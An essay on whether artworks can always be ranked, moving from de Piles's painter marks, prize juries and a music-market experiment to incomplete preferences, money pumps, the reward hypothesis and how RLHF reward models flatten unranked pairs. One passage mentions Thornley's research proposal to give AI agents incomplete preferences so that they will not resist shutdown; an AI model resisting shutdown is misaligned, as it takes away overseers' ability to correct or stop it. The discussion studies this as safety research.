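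In *Values of Art* (1995), the British philosopher Malcolm Budd identifies a work's artistic value with the intrinsic value of the experience it offers, and claims that this value is incommensurable. If he means only that artistic value has no unit of measurement, critics could still rank every pair of works, as Sen's example of apples and bananas showed. His claim counts against a single best work only if he means that, for some pairs of works, neither is better and the two are not equally good. That seems plausible when the experiences are as different as those of a comedy and a requiem.

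### Painters marked out of twenty

In 1708 the French critic Roger de Piles published a table in which he marked 56 painters from 0 to 20 for composition, drawing, colour and expression. He gave no overall marks, and he said he made the table mostly to amuse himself. The art historian Ernst Gombrich later called the exercise a "notorious aberration".

The table shows his marks for six of the painters. The marks for Rembrandt and Michelangelo come from Ginsburgh (2003), *Awards, Success and Aesthetic Quality in the Arts*, and the other four painters' marks come from Ginsburgh and Weyers. The last two columns are derived from the marks.

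| Painter | Composition | Drawing | Colour | Expression | Sum | Which of the others he is better than |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raphael | 17 | 18 | 12 | 18 | 65 | Le Brun, Poussin, Michelangelo |
| Rubens | 18 | 13 | 17 | 17 | 65 | Rembrandt |
| Le Brun | 16 | 16 | 8 | 16 | 56 | none |
| Poussin | 15 | 17 | 6 | 15 | 53 | Michelangelo |
| Rembrandt | 15 | 6 | 17 | 12 | 50 | none |
| Michelangelo | 8 | 17 | 4 | 8 | 37 | none |

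Ten of the 15 pairs are unranked. If the four dimensions were independent, we would expect about 13, so the marks are somewhat correlated. Raphael and Rubens are both maximal, and neither is better than the other, because Raphael leads in drawing and expression and Rubens in composition and colour. De Piles probably thought Rubens a greater painter than Poussin, but Poussin has the higher mark for drawing, and Ginsburgh and Weyers point out that de Piles never claimed in the table that Rubens was greater.

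Ranking all six painters requires a rule for combining the marks, and who comes first depends on the rule. Raphael and Rubens tie if we add up their marks. In the 1750s some mathematicians proposed multiplying them instead, which puts Rubens ahead by 67,626 to 66,096. We could also rank the painters by the most important property and use the others only to break ties, which puts Rubens first if that property is composition and Raphael first if it is drawing.

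The tie at 65 is weak evidence that the two painters are equally good. One more mark for Raphael's colour would put him ahead on both the sum and the product. An admirer of both painters may well deny that such a small improvement would make Raphael the greater artist. If the admirer is right, the small-improvement argument implies that the two were never equal.

Raphael's ranking above Le Brun, which Ginsburgh and Weyers call indisputable, holds only for someone who accepts de Piles's marks. When French critics of his time quarrelled over whether colour or drawing mattered more in painting, de Piles defended Rubens and colour against the supporters of Poussin. Many people today would reject the 8 for composition that leaves Michelangelo below Poussin. Refusing to trade one merit against another makes a comparison more cautious, but the result still depends on the taste of whoever gave the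 marks.

### Why a panel may split

When audiences or juries choose between works, three different situations can produce the same result. Suppose 100 readers each choose between poem A, which is musical, and poem C, which is insightful, and each poem gets 50 votes. The readers may disagree, with half firmly preferring A and half firmly preferring C. Each reader may instead be inconsistent, with a preference that would often change by the following week. Or every reader may judge that neither poem is better and that they are not equally good either, and pick one only because the form requires an answer.

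Researchers could identify the first situation by asking the same readers again a week later, since nearly all of them would repeat their choice. In the other two situations, only about half would. To tell those two apart, researchers would have to let readers answer "neither" and then apply the small-improvement test, using a slightly better version of A. Readers for whom the poems are unranked may still consistently answer "neither". Even then, the answers would only show how people judge the poems, and people can be wrong about whether a ranking exists.

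Adding up scores hides these differences. *Wine Stars & Bars* (Bodington, 2025) makes this point about wine competitions, nearly all of which choose their winners by summing the judges' ratings. The same total can come from billions of combinations of ratings, from complete agreement to apparent randomness. Five judges who each give a wine 6 out of 10 produce a total of 30, and so do five who give it 10, 10, 6, 2 and 2. There are 7,051 ways for five judges to reach 30 with whole marks from 0 to 10.

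### The evidence from prizes

The choices of prize juries provide the most direct argument that merits can be combined. Ginsburgh and Weyers studied the 270 films nominated for the best-film Oscar between 1950 and 2003. They scored awards such as directing, acting and writing as 1 or 0 and estimated how much weight each carried in the choice of best film. Directing had a weight of 2.342, the screenplay 1.157, costumes 1.059, the leading actor 0.668 and editing 0.614. The other awards had no detectable weight.

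With these weights, the film with the highest total won in 45 of the 54 years used to set them, and in seven of the next ten. Picking one of the five nominees at random each year would match the winner in about 11 of the 54 years and two of the ten. The Academy's members therefore chose as if each award had a fairly stable weight, with directing counting for slightly more than screenplay and costumes together.

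This is good evidence that a group's choices can follow a single scale, but weaker evidence that merit does. People may vote for a director because they love the whole film, so that their votes on its parts reflect their opinion of the whole. The rules also require a winner, so members who found two films impossible to rank still had to vote for one of them, and the results would not show their difficulty.

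The Queen Elisabeth piano competition in Belgium shows that a jury's ranking can depend on more than talent. The organisers draw lots for the order in which the 12 finalists play, two each evening for six evenings. *Nominees, winners, and losers* (Ginsburgh and Weyers, 2013) reports the results of the 11 competitions held between 1952 and 1991. Of the 66 finalists who played on the first three evenings, 16 finished in the top four, compared with 28 of the 66 who played on the last three. Because the order was drawn by lot, only luck could have made the later group more talented on average. Either the judges' standards drifted during the week or the early finalists played below their usual level. The figures are evidence of inconsistency, but they do not settle whether the pianists have a true ranking that a better procedure would find.

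Ginsburgh and Weyers also compared Oscar winners with films' reputations decades later. They measured a film's quality by counting its appearances on 15 lists, mostly from the late 1990s, of the 100 best films. In 31 of 66 years, at least one losing nominee appeared on more lists than the winner, and 15 winners appeared on none. *The Greatest Show on Earth*, which won in 1953, is on none. *High Noon*, which lost to it, is on eight, and *Singin' in the Rain*, which voters did not nominate, is on 14.

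The Academy did much better than chance, although these results look bad for it. The winner tied with the best of the losing nominees in nine years and came first outright in the other 26. Each winner competed with at least four other films, so a winner chosen by lot would have come first outright in at most about 13 years. Some of the gap may exist because winning an Oscar helps a film get onto such lists.

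The judges of the Booker Prize for fiction did no better than chance on a similar test. For the 13 prizes from 1969 to 1981, the researchers counted how many editions of each shortlisted book appeared between 11 and 20 years after the judges selected it. The winner had the most editions in three of the 13 years, tied for the most in two, and trailed at least one losing book in eight. A winner drawn at random from each shortlist would have had the most in about three. Thirteen prizes are few, and the number of editions is a rough measure of literary merit, so this result does not show that the shortlisted novels were equally good or unranked.

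Ginsburgh and Weyers propose that juries should name about five equal winners without ranking them. In terms of partial orderings, a jury would publish its maximal set instead of claiming to have found a single best work. Their reason is that juries can't reliably identify the best work, which would be true even if there were one. Sharing the prize would also be sensible if the nominees had no order of merit, as long as nobody took it to mean that they were exactly equal. As a bolder precedent, Ginsburgh and Weyers mention that the poet W. H. Auden, who judged a competition for young American poets from 1947 to 1959, refused to choose a winner in two of those years.

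### The test of time

Hume thought that authority or prejudice could make a bad poet popular for a while, and that envy could reduce the applause for a good one, but that only real merit won lasting admiration. He would therefore not have expected a jury to get everything right within a year. Homer had pleased readers in Athens and Rome two thousand years before, and in Hume's time he still pleased readers in Paris and London, despite every change of religion, government and language. If a canon results from this long filtering, it may contain rankings that no single generation of critics could establish.

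There is some evidence that rankings of artists last. According to *Taste Endures!* (2013), works by the painters de Piles rated higher overall brought greater financial returns and won more praise from critics over the following three centuries than works by those he rated lower. His taste therefore can't have been merely private or a passing fashion. However, his book may have influenced some of the later buyers and critics, which would make their agreement with him less impressive.

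A lasting tendency also leaves many pairs undecided. Painters with high marks can generally outlast painters with low ones even if there is no answer about whether Raphael or Rubens, who have the same total, is better. The test of time is best at separating works that people still read from those they have forgotten. Hume, for example, says that Homer, Virgil and Terence have kept their place, but not which of the three is greatest.

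The test also depends on how reputations spread. Hume thinks that most people have only a faint perception of beauty but can enjoy a fine passage when someone points it out, and that everyone won over to a great poet wins over others. He thinks this is how the judgement of a few good critics reaches everyone else. But if admiration spreads this way, an early accident could decide which works become famous. Piano competitions may be an example. Ginsburgh and Weyers report that finalists with better ranks have more successful careers, even though luck in the draw affects the ranks.

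### The same songs in eight worlds

Nobody can rerun history to check whether Homer would win again. For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) built a small music market that they could run several times. They recruited 14,341 people, mostly from a website for teenagers and young adults, and offered them 48 songs by unknown bands. Participants could play any song, had to rate it from one to five stars while listening, and could then download it for free.

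The researchers assigned a fifth of the participants at random to an independent group, who saw only the names of the bands and songs. They divided the rest among eight separate "worlds", where people could also see how many times earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. Each song started with no downloads in every world. In the first of two experiments, which had 7,149 participants, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, which had 7,192 participants, people in the eight worlds saw the songs in a single column with the most downloaded at the top.

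Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its share of downloads in the independent group. In all eight worlds of both experiments, downloads were more unequal than in the independent group, so hits were bigger and failures were worse. Different songs also became hits in different worlds. A song's share of downloads differed more between two worlds than between two random halves of the independent group, each about the size of a world. Both effects were greater in the second experiment, where the display made popularity more obvious. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

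Each world therefore produced a complete ranking of 48 songs that looked like a popular verdict, but the rankings conflicted. Small early differences in downloads had influenced later choices. The researchers had assigned people to worlds at random, so differences in taste did not explain why the rankings differed. Someone who saw only one world could easily have mistaken the effects of influence for a shared judgement of quality.

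The pattern resembles Hume's distinction between comparing writers as unequal as Milton and Ogilby and comparing works of similar merit. Large differences in quality usually survived social influence, but smaller ones often did not. This gives some reason to trust that the writers in a canon belong there, but less reason to trust their order. The comparison with literature is loose, because the participants chose free songs over a few months, while epics have been reread for centuries. Homer also won over foreigners and later generations. That would be strong evidence if they had formed their opinions independently, but most of them knew his reputation before they read him.

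The experiment does not show whether any two songs are unranked. Half of the participants listened to at most one song, so they could not have compared all 48. The researchers measured quality only by popularity among people who could not see each other's choices. They also did not test whether individuals were consistent, because each person could take part only once.

### Shared and individual taste

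In *Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains than for artifacts of human culture* (2018), the psychologist Edward Vessel and his colleagues asked people to individually rate images of faces, natural landscapes, buildings and artworks. People agreed much more about the faces and landscapes than about the buildings and artworks.

This suggests that an average rating describes individual viewers less well for art than for faces. If half of the viewers rate a painting 9 and half rate it 3, its average is 6, a rating that no viewer gave. A gallery that relied on averages would treat this painting as equal to one that everyone rates 6, even though every viewer rated one of the two higher.

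Low agreement between people can also result from inconsistency, so researchers need to measure how consistently each person rates the same works. If people's ratings of a set of paintings correlate at only 0.5 with their own ratings a week later, then even two people with identical tastes would correlate at only about 0.5 with each other. In that case, an actual correlation of 0.4 between people would mean that most of the apparent disagreement is noise, while a correlation of 0.1 would mean that real differences in taste account for nearly half of it.

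Ratings of this kind can't show which works a person would leave unranked, even if that person is perfectly consistent. Someone who gives every painting a number has ranked every pair, including any pair they would have refused to rank if they had seen the two side by side. Strong agreement between viewers wouldn't help either, because a thousand of them could all give 8 to both a Raphael and a Rubens and still deny that the two are equally good.

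## Whether a rational evaluator must rank everything

Economists have traditionally counted completeness as part of rationality. Applied to preferences, it means that for any two options, a person must either prefer one or be indifferent between them. Someone who says that neither Raphael nor Rubens is the better painter, and also that they are not equally good, breaks this rule. If the rule is sound, critics who leave works unranked are irrational.

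Completeness is one of four axioms in the theory of expected utility, which the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s. The theory covers lotteries, meaning options that lead to different outcomes with known probabilities. Besides completeness, it requires:

- transitivity, in the sense already defined;
- independence: someone who prefers poem X to poem Y must also prefer a coin toss between X and Z to the same coin toss between Y and Z, whatever Z is and however the coin is weighted;
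- continuity: if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then at some probability a lottery between X and Z is exactly as good as Y.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when a utility function represents them. Such a function gives each outcome a number, its utility, and the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

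If preferences are incomplete, meaning that some pairs of options are unranked, no single function can represent them, because any two numbers assigned to an unranked pair would imply either a ranking or a tie.

### Doubts about the axiom

Von Neumann and Morgenstern were themselves not sure of the completeness axiom. In a passage quoted in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, 2001), they conceded that a person may not always be able to decide which of two alternatives they prefer. They thought a theory without the axiom would need a "many-dimensional vector concept of utility", but did not work one out.

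In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Robert Aumann (1962) called completeness, the requirement that a person can compare any two options, "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms of utility theory. Real people violate the others too, but he found completeness hard to accept even as a standard they ought to meet. In his example, a person prefers a cup of cocoa to a lottery with a 75 per cent chance of coffee and a 25 per cent chance of tea, but prefers the lottery if the odds are reversed. The person may still be unwilling to name the exact odds at which their preference changes, and Aumann asked whether it is rational to force them to. He raised the same doubt about situations the person will never face and about problems too complex for intuition.

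Aumann's question is about what rationality requires, so it remains even if, as a defender of the ignorance view could say, the exact odds exist and the person has not discovered them. Completeness requires people to have a judgement about every pair, whereas transitivity forbids certain combinations of judgements, such as preferring X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Someone who has no view about A and C has not contradicted themselves, so a defender of completeness needs some other reason to call them irrational.

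Aumann also showed that much of utility theory remains without the completeness axiom. A function can still give X a higher number than Y whenever X is better, but a higher number no longer implies that X is better. The option with the highest number is still maximal, meaning that no other option is better than it. For instance, an editor who adds up the marks for music and insight will print A or C, both of which are maximal. The editor cannot tell from the total whether the winner was better than the other poems or merely unranked against them.

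### Completing a partial ordering

In 1930 the Polish mathematician Edward Szpilrajn proved that any partial ordering can be extended to a complete one that keeps every ranking it already contains. For a finite set, one can do this by picking an unranked pair, putting either item above the other, adding any rankings that transitivity then requires, and repeating until every pair is ranked. If a critic puts D above A, for example, B must also go above A, because B is better than D. This cannot produce a contradiction, because the critic only adds rankings to pairs that had none.

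A partial ordering can usually be completed in many ways. Among poems A to D, only one pair is ranked, with B above D. Four poems can be put in 24 different orders without ties, and B is above D in half of them, so there are 12 ways to complete the ordering. Allowing ties raises the number to 31. Of the 12 without ties, six put B first, three put A first, three put C first and none put D first. Any maximal work can come first in some complete ordering, since no other work is ranked above it.

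*Coordinate-free utility theory* (2025) infers from Szpilrajn's theorem that every incomplete preference has at least one utility function that represents it. Such a function always exists for written texts, because scores can record any complete ordering of them. But it represents the preference only in Aumann's weak sense. It keeps a critic's rankings and adds others that the critic never made, and the critic's judgements give no reason to choose those additions over their opposites.

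### Several functions that must agree

A set of functions can describe a partial ordering without adding anything to it. Under a multi-utility representation, X is at least as good as Y exactly when every function in the set gives X at least as high a number as Y. For lotteries, the comparison uses expected numbers:

p is at least as good as q if and only if E_p(u) ≥ E_q(u) for every function u in the set U.

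Two functions are enough to represent the ordering of poems A to D. One scores each poem by its mark for music and ranks them A, B, D, C. The other uses the mark for insight and ranks them C, B, D, A. The only ranking the two share is B above D, which is also the only ranking in the original ordering. They place A and C in opposite orders, so that pair is unranked.

Dubra and colleagues proved that a partial ordering of lotteries has a representation of this kind if it satisfies independence and a slightly stronger form of continuity. Their proof covers any finite list of outcomes and many infinite ones. In *On the multi-utility representation of preference relations*, Evren and Ok (2011) studied orderings of outcomes without lotteries and found that the conditions for such a representation are surprisingly weak, except when the set of functions has to be finite. For a finite list of works,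 a finite set always exists, and it needs at most as many functions as there are works in the largest group in which no two are ranked against each other. In the example, that group is A, B and C.

More than one set of functions can describe the same ordering. Adding a weighted sum of music and insight to the two functions leaves the ordering unchanged, because if X scores at least as high as Y on both merits, it also does so on any weighted sum of them. Similarly, critics who accept every weight on music from 40 to 60 per cent need only two functions, one for each end of the range, because a work that scores higher than another at both ends also scores higher at every weight in between.

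A set of functions therefore preserves the difference between pairs that the critics ranked and pairs that they didn't, which a single score loses. Evren (2012), in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations*, compares an evaluator of this kind to a coalition that ranks one option above another only if no member objects. Such an evaluator is just as consistent as one with a single function, but finding all the maximal options under many functions may be much harder than maximising one.

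### What a weighted sum never chooses

An editor who needs one number for each poem has to choose among the possible completions of the partial ordering. The usual method, a weighted sum, excludes half of them. If w is the weight on music, A scores 1 + 8w and C scores 9 − 8w. These two scores always add up to 10, so at least one of them is 5 or more, while B scores 4 at every weight. No weighting can therefore put B first, although no poem in the set ranks above it in the partial ordering.

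As w rises from 0 to 1, the weighted sum produces six orders without ties: CBDA, CBAD, CABD, ACBD, ABCD and ABDC. These are all the completions with A or C at the top. It produces none of the six with B at the top. Other rules do:

| Rule | A | B | C | D | First place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 5 | 4 | 5 | 3 | A and C |
| 60 per cent of the weight on music | 5.8 | 4 | 4.2 | 3 | A |
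| The lower of the two marks | 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 | B |
| The product of the marks | 9 | 16 | 9 | 9 | B |

An editor who scores each poem by its lower mark is looking for balance, and B is the most balanced of the good poems. The rule needs a tie-breaker, since it would give B the same score as a plainly better poem with 9 for music and 4 for insight. Adding a hundredth of each poem's total marks to its score would fix this.

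On a graph of the two marks, B lies below the straight line from A to C. A weighted sum can rank a balanced poem first only if the poem reaches that line. Even a poem that scores 5.1 on both merits comes first only when the weight on music is between 48.75 and 51.25 per cent. Outside that range, either A or C comes first.

If 1,000 works have independent marks for two merits, about 7.5 are undominated on average, as calculated earlier. If the marks are also spread evenly along each scale, Alfréd Rényi and Rolf Sulanke's 1963 formula implies that only five or six of those works can come first under some weighting. Unlike the number of undominated works, this number depends on the distances between marks as well as their order.

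One argument for excluding B is that a fair coin toss between A and C gives an expected 5 for music and 5 for insight, more than B's 4 for each. Evren shows that when every mixture of the available options is also available, and the ordering meets certain conditions, each maximal option comes first under some function in the set. When mixtures are not available, maximising single functions is a stricter standard than maximality and rules out options such as B. Excluding B is reasonable for an editor with hundreds of pages to fill, who could print A on half of them and C on the other half and give readers more music and insight on average than B would. It is less reasonable for an editor with one page, because the coin toss will produce either a melodious poem with almost no insight or the reverse.

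### The money pump

The best-known argument that rationality requires completeness is that people with incomplete preferences can trade their way to a loss. The editor described earlier, who swaps A+ for C and then C for A because neither swap is for a worse poem, loses a point of insight and gains nothing. Since A+ is better than A, the editor should then be willing to pay a trader at least a little, say £1, to exchange A for A+. The editor now has the original poem and £1 less, and the trader can offer C again, repeating a cycle that philosophers call a money pump.

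Complete preferences protect against this if they are transitive. Suppose the editor scores every poem and never swaps a poem for one with a lower score. A+ must score higher than A, so any series of swaps from A+ to A would include at least one that lowers the score, which the editor would refuse.

Johan Gustafsson defends the argument in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). The pump against incomplete preferences is weaker in one way than the pump against circular ones, because the editor does not prefer C to A+ or A to C and could refuse either swap. Gustafsson thinks it is enough that each swap is permissible. The editor could then go from a poem to a plainly worse version of it without making a mistake, and Gustafsson takes this to be a defect in the preferences themselves.

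One defence against the money pump is never to choose an option worse than one already turned down. The editor who gave up A+ for C would then refuse to trade C for A, because A is worse than A+. The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that AI agents with incomplete preferences can avoid the pump this way, and he has proposed giving agents such preferences so that they will not resist being shut down.

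Under this policy, the editor never has to refuse an improvement. Suppose the poem in hand is not worse than any poem turned down so far, and someone offers a better one. If the new poem were worse than some rejected poem, then by transitivity the poem in hand would also be worse than that rejected poem, which contradicts the assumption. So the editor can accept the new poem, and will always end with a poem that is not worse than any offered along the way.

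Gustafsson objects that the policy makes the past matter when it should not. He holds that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the person can still bring about. Imagine two editors who both hold C and are both offered A. One turned down A+ last week, and the other has never seen it. Thornley's policy forbids the swap only for the first editor, although both are choosing between the same two poems.

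The pump works against incomplete preferences if past options are irrelevant, but it is not obvious that they are. The editor who turned down A+ can see that accepting A would complete a series of choices that ends in a loss, while the other editor's choices form no such series. People who want their decisions to make sense together have a reason to consider the options they turned down. This editor loses nothing by doing so, since keeping C is just as permissible as taking A.

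Sami Petersen has shown formally that agents with incomplete preferences need not follow dominated strategies, meaning plans that are worse than another plan they could have followed. For an editor who starts with A+, a plan that ends with A is worse than refusing every swap. An editor who compares whole plans will rule it out from the start and can still choose to end with either A+ or C.

An editor can avoid the pump without settling which poem is better. A defender of completeness might reply that the editor is acting on a complete ordering, one that places C at least as high as A+ and therefore above A. That ordering describes the editor's choices in one round of trading, but if the editor starts with C the following month and has never turned down A+ in that round, the policy permits swapping C for A. The editor avoids a loss in both rounds, yet no single complete ordering fits both,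 because C would have to be above A in the first and no higher than A in the second.

### Revising a draft that is never judged worse

The same problem can affect a program that writes by revision. Suppose that a language model proposes a new version of a poem, a judge compares it with the current draft, and the program keeps the new version unless the judge calls it worse. This seems safe, since no single revision makes the poem worse. But if the judge follows the cautious rule, which allows no trade-offs, a superb poem can become a dreadful one in two revisions:

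1. The first draft has 9 for music and 9 for insight.
2. The program accepts a version with 10 and 1, because its music is better.
3. It then accepts a version with 1 and 2, because its insight is better than that of the draft before it.

A judge willing to make some trade-offs slows the decline but does not prevent it. Suppose the judge rejects a version only if it scores lower than the current one at every weight on music from 40 to 60 per cent. Starting from a draft with 5 for both merits, the judge could then accept versions with 0 and 9, 7 and 0, 0 and 5, and finally 4 and 0. Each beats the version before it at one end of the range, yet the last is far worse than the original at every weight. The example shows only that the acceptance rule does not prevent the decline, since a model used to improve the poem may rarely propose such versions.

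The developer could make the program accept only versions that the judge calls better. The poem would then never get worse, but the program would keep a draft like A+ and reject C, no matter how many readers might have preferred C. Thornley's less restrictive policy lets the program move from A+ to C but stops it from then moving to A. The program has to remember rejected drafts, but only those that are not worse than any other rejected draft, because any version worse than a rejected draft is also worse than one of these.

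Gustafsson's objection has little force here. Unlike a trader, whose earlier offers may be gone, the program can save every draft and choose from the maximal ones at the end. It therefore doesn't need a rule that depends on lost opportunities, and it can be exploited only if it discards its earlier drafts.

### Whether every goal can be a number

Many AI developers use a framework that assumes completeness. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect as much scalar reward as possible. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of the field, proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected total of such a reward. In *Reward is Enough* (2021), David Silver, Sutton and two co-authors suggested that intelligence itself can also be understood as serving to maximise reward. They wrote that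 a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, and treated learning with several separate objectives as a special case.

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, replied that scalar rewards are the special case, since a single number is a list with one entry. They argued that a system with a separate reward for each objective can adapt quickly when priorities change, because it has been learning about every objective. They also pointed out that no linear weighting favours options that, like B, lie in the dents of the Pareto front (the set of undominated options). Their example from language was an agent trying to persuade another without damaging its trust.

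The point about dents is an objection to weighted sums but not to all single-number scores, since ranking by the lower of the two marks also uses a single number and puts B first. Vamplew and colleagues also give the example of a lexicographic ordering, in which one merit has absolute priority and the other only breaks ties. They say that no single number can represent this ordering, which is true if the marks can take any value on a continuous scale. But if music and insight are marked in whole numbers from 0 to 10, the score 11 × music + insight gives music absolute priority, because one more point of music outweighs any possible difference in insight.

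The same difficulty arises with lotteries. Suppose X scores 5 for music and 9 for insight, Y scores 5 and 5, and Z scores 4 and 5. If expected music has absolute priority and insight only breaks ties, X is better than Y and Y is better than Z. But a lottery between X and Z with any chance of Z has less expected music than Y, so it is worse than Y. Continuity requires some lottery between X and Z to be exactly as good as Y, and none is. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) identifies continuity as the axiom that makes a single number sufficient.

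The agent that Vamplew and colleagues describe still satisfies completeness, because it maximises some measure of utility that captures the desired trade-offs. Separate rewards let it use more kinds of measure and change the measure later, but once it has one, it can rank any two options.

### Which axiom a goal breaks

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives the exact conditions under which the hypothesis holds. It treats a goal as a preference ordering over histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and over lotteries between histories. It proves that a reward which depends only on the latest step can represent the goal if and only if the ordering satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms and a fifth, which concerns how preferences carry over when the same step is added before two different histories.

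"Settling the Reward Hypothesis" lists completeness as its first axiom. The axiom permits being equally satisfied with an apple and a banana, but rules out having no preference at all. For the latter case, the paper cites Chang's discussion of virtues such as justice and mercy, and it notes that Aumann and others have developed theories without the axiom. The paper neither affirms nor refutes the reward hypothesis, but gives the conditions under which it holds. Because these conditions are necessary as well as sufficient, no scalar reward can represent a goal that leaves even one pair of histories unranked.

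Other goals rank everything but fail for different reasons. Suppose an editor wants as much music as possible on average, provided that average insight is at least 4. B meets the condition and A does not, so the editor prefers B. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the editor gets the chosen poem or C. Both lotteries meet the condition, but the one with A has more expected music, 5 compared with 2.5, so the editor's preference reverses, which violates independence. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to explain why scalar rewards cannot always capture goals with constraints.

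Rewarding a poet separately for each poem creates another problem. Suppose an editor scores a two-poem collection by adding up its marks for each merit and taking the lower total. A and C together have 10 for music and 10 for insight, so the collection scores 10, while two poems like B score 8. If the editor instead rewards each poem by its own lower mark, A and C earn 1 each and poems like B earn 4 each, so the poet does better by writing two poems like B. To reward the collection correctly, the editor would have to make each poem's reward depend on what the poet has already written, giving C 9 points when it follows A and 1 point when it comes first.

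*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) had already shown that rewards without this kind of memory cannot express every task. A two-stanza poem can illustrate one type of counterexample. Each stanza is either rhymed or unrhymed, and the poem is acceptable only if the stanzas differ. Suppose each stanza earns its own reward. The two acceptable poems together contain a rhymed and an unrhymed version of each stanza, and so do the two unacceptable ones. Both pairs therefore have the same combined reward, so the acceptable poems can't both score higher than the unacceptable ones. A reward for the second stanza that takes the first into account solves the problem.

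More memory does not help with incompleteness. A developer who scores a text only once it is finished can give it any score, but A and C will still get either equal or different scores.

### Later work on incomplete goals

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also concludes from the theorem that, if the reward hypothesis is true, reward functions can encode only goals that exclude incomparability. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) argue that a reward of 7 has no meaning on its own and gets one only from the preferences it stands for, so two reward functions mean the same thing if they produce the same ordering. On this account, giving A and C equal rewards can only mean indifference between them, even if the person who assigned the rewards meant that the two couldn't be ranked.

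*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) presents evolution as a real example of incompleteness. Organisms in different ecological niches, such as grass and grasshoppers, cannot be placed in a single order of merit, and evolution keeps adding new kinds without any of them dominating the rest. The paper concludes that no scalar reward could represent such an open-ended goal. But Vamplew and colleagues, who also reject scalar rewards, describe evolution as optimising a single objective, reproductive fitness. In their account, the conflicting objectives are inside the organisms, which have to balance hunger, pain and social bonds. The lack of a ranking between grass and grasshoppers also doesn't show that any agent has an incomplete goal, because evolution may have no goal at all. A critic who has thought hard about A and C and declines to rank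 them is a clearer example of incompleteness.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that developers who want to respect competing values have to abandon completeness, and that forcing people to choose between options they cannot compare can make fully rational people look less than rational. Suppose a reader would never choose A over A+, but cannot compare either of them with C. If the form allows the answer "neither", the reader may give it both for A+ and C and for C and A. If the form doesn't allow it, the same reader may pick C over A+ and then A over C. Anyone who takes those answers as preferences will wrongly infer that the reader ranks A above A+.

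## What reward training does with works that cannot be ranked

Developers train language models on large collections of forced choices like the one between A+ and C. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has three steps:

1. People look at two outputs for the same prompt and choose the better one.
2. Developers fit a reward model to these choices.
3. They train the writing model (the writer, for short) to produce outputs with higher rewards, and penalise it for moving far from the model it started as.

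The second step usually relies on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(x) is the reward for output x, then

P(x beats y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x) − r(y))).

The chance that one output is chosen over another depends only on the difference between their rewards. A difference of 0 gives each output a 50 per cent chance, a difference of 1 gives the output with the higher reward a 73 per cent chance, and a difference of 2.2 gives it a 90 per cent chance. Fitting the model means finding the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. For example, *RLMR* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) fitted a reward model for creative writing to 200,000 samples, each with a prompt, two responses and a person's choice between them.

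In the third step, the writer maximises its average reward minus β times a penalty. The penalty, called the KL divergence, measures how far the writer's probabilities have moved from their starting values, and β is a positive number that sets how much this counts. The best the writer can do is to give each output the probability

π(x) = π₀(x) × e^(r(x)/β) / Z,

where π₀(x) is the starting probability and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) includes a proof for any finite list of outputs. Real training only approximates this result, but the formula shows where the training leads. For any two outputs, it multiplies the starting odds by e raised to the difference in reward divided by β.

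### An even split becomes a tie

Suppose the judges split evenly between A, the musical poem, and C, the insightful one. The Bradley–Terry formula gives 50 per cent only when the difference in reward is zero, so the reward model gives A and C equal rewards. The rewards are equal whether the judges thought the poems equally good, disagreed about which was better or thought they could not be ranked. Letting judges answer "neither" does not help if the developers count that answer as half a win for each poem.

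If A+ beats A 90 per cent of the time, its reward must be about 2.2 higher than A's. Since A and C have equal rewards, A+ must also lead C by about 2.2, so the model predicts that A+ will beat C 90 per cent of the time. But judges who cannot rank C against either version may still split evenly between A+ and C.

This is the small-improvement test again, and applying it to the judges' answers implies that A and C were never equally good. The reward model can represent an even split only by assigning equal rewards, so it cannot reflect this conclusion.

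If the judges compare all three pairs equally often, no set of rewards fits the results exactly. The closest fit gives A+ a reward of 0.58, C a reward of 0 and A a reward of −0.58.

| Pair | Judges' choices | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A+ against A | 90% for A+ | 76% for A+ |
| A+ against C | 50% for A+ | 64% for A+ |
| C against A | 50% for C | 64% for C |

The model understates the one preference the judges hold and adds two they don't hold. More judgements of the same kind would not correct these errors, because the formula causes them.

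### How a small majority takes over

Suppose that 60 per cent of annotators prefer a cheerful poem and 40 per cent a mournful one. The cheerful poem's reward is higher by the natural logarithm of 60/40, which is 0.405. If β is 0.1 and the writer was equally likely to produce either poem before training, the odds of the cheerful poem become e^4.05, or about 58 to 1, so it makes up about 98 per cent of the outputs.

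The table shows how often the writer produces the cheerful poem for different majorities and values of β, again starting from equal odds.

| Annotators who prefer the cheerful poem | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 75% | 75% | 90% | over 99.9% |

When β is 1, the writer's outputs match the annotators' split exactly. When β is smaller, the writer exaggerates the majority.

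Training can almost eliminate C from the writer's outputs, although the judges never ranked A+ above it. If the reward model scores A and C equally and gives A+ a 90 per cent chance of beating A, a β of 0.1 makes A+ about 3.5 billion times as likely as C, from equal starting odds. Even with the compromise rewards of 0.58 and 0, A+ is more than 300 times as likely.

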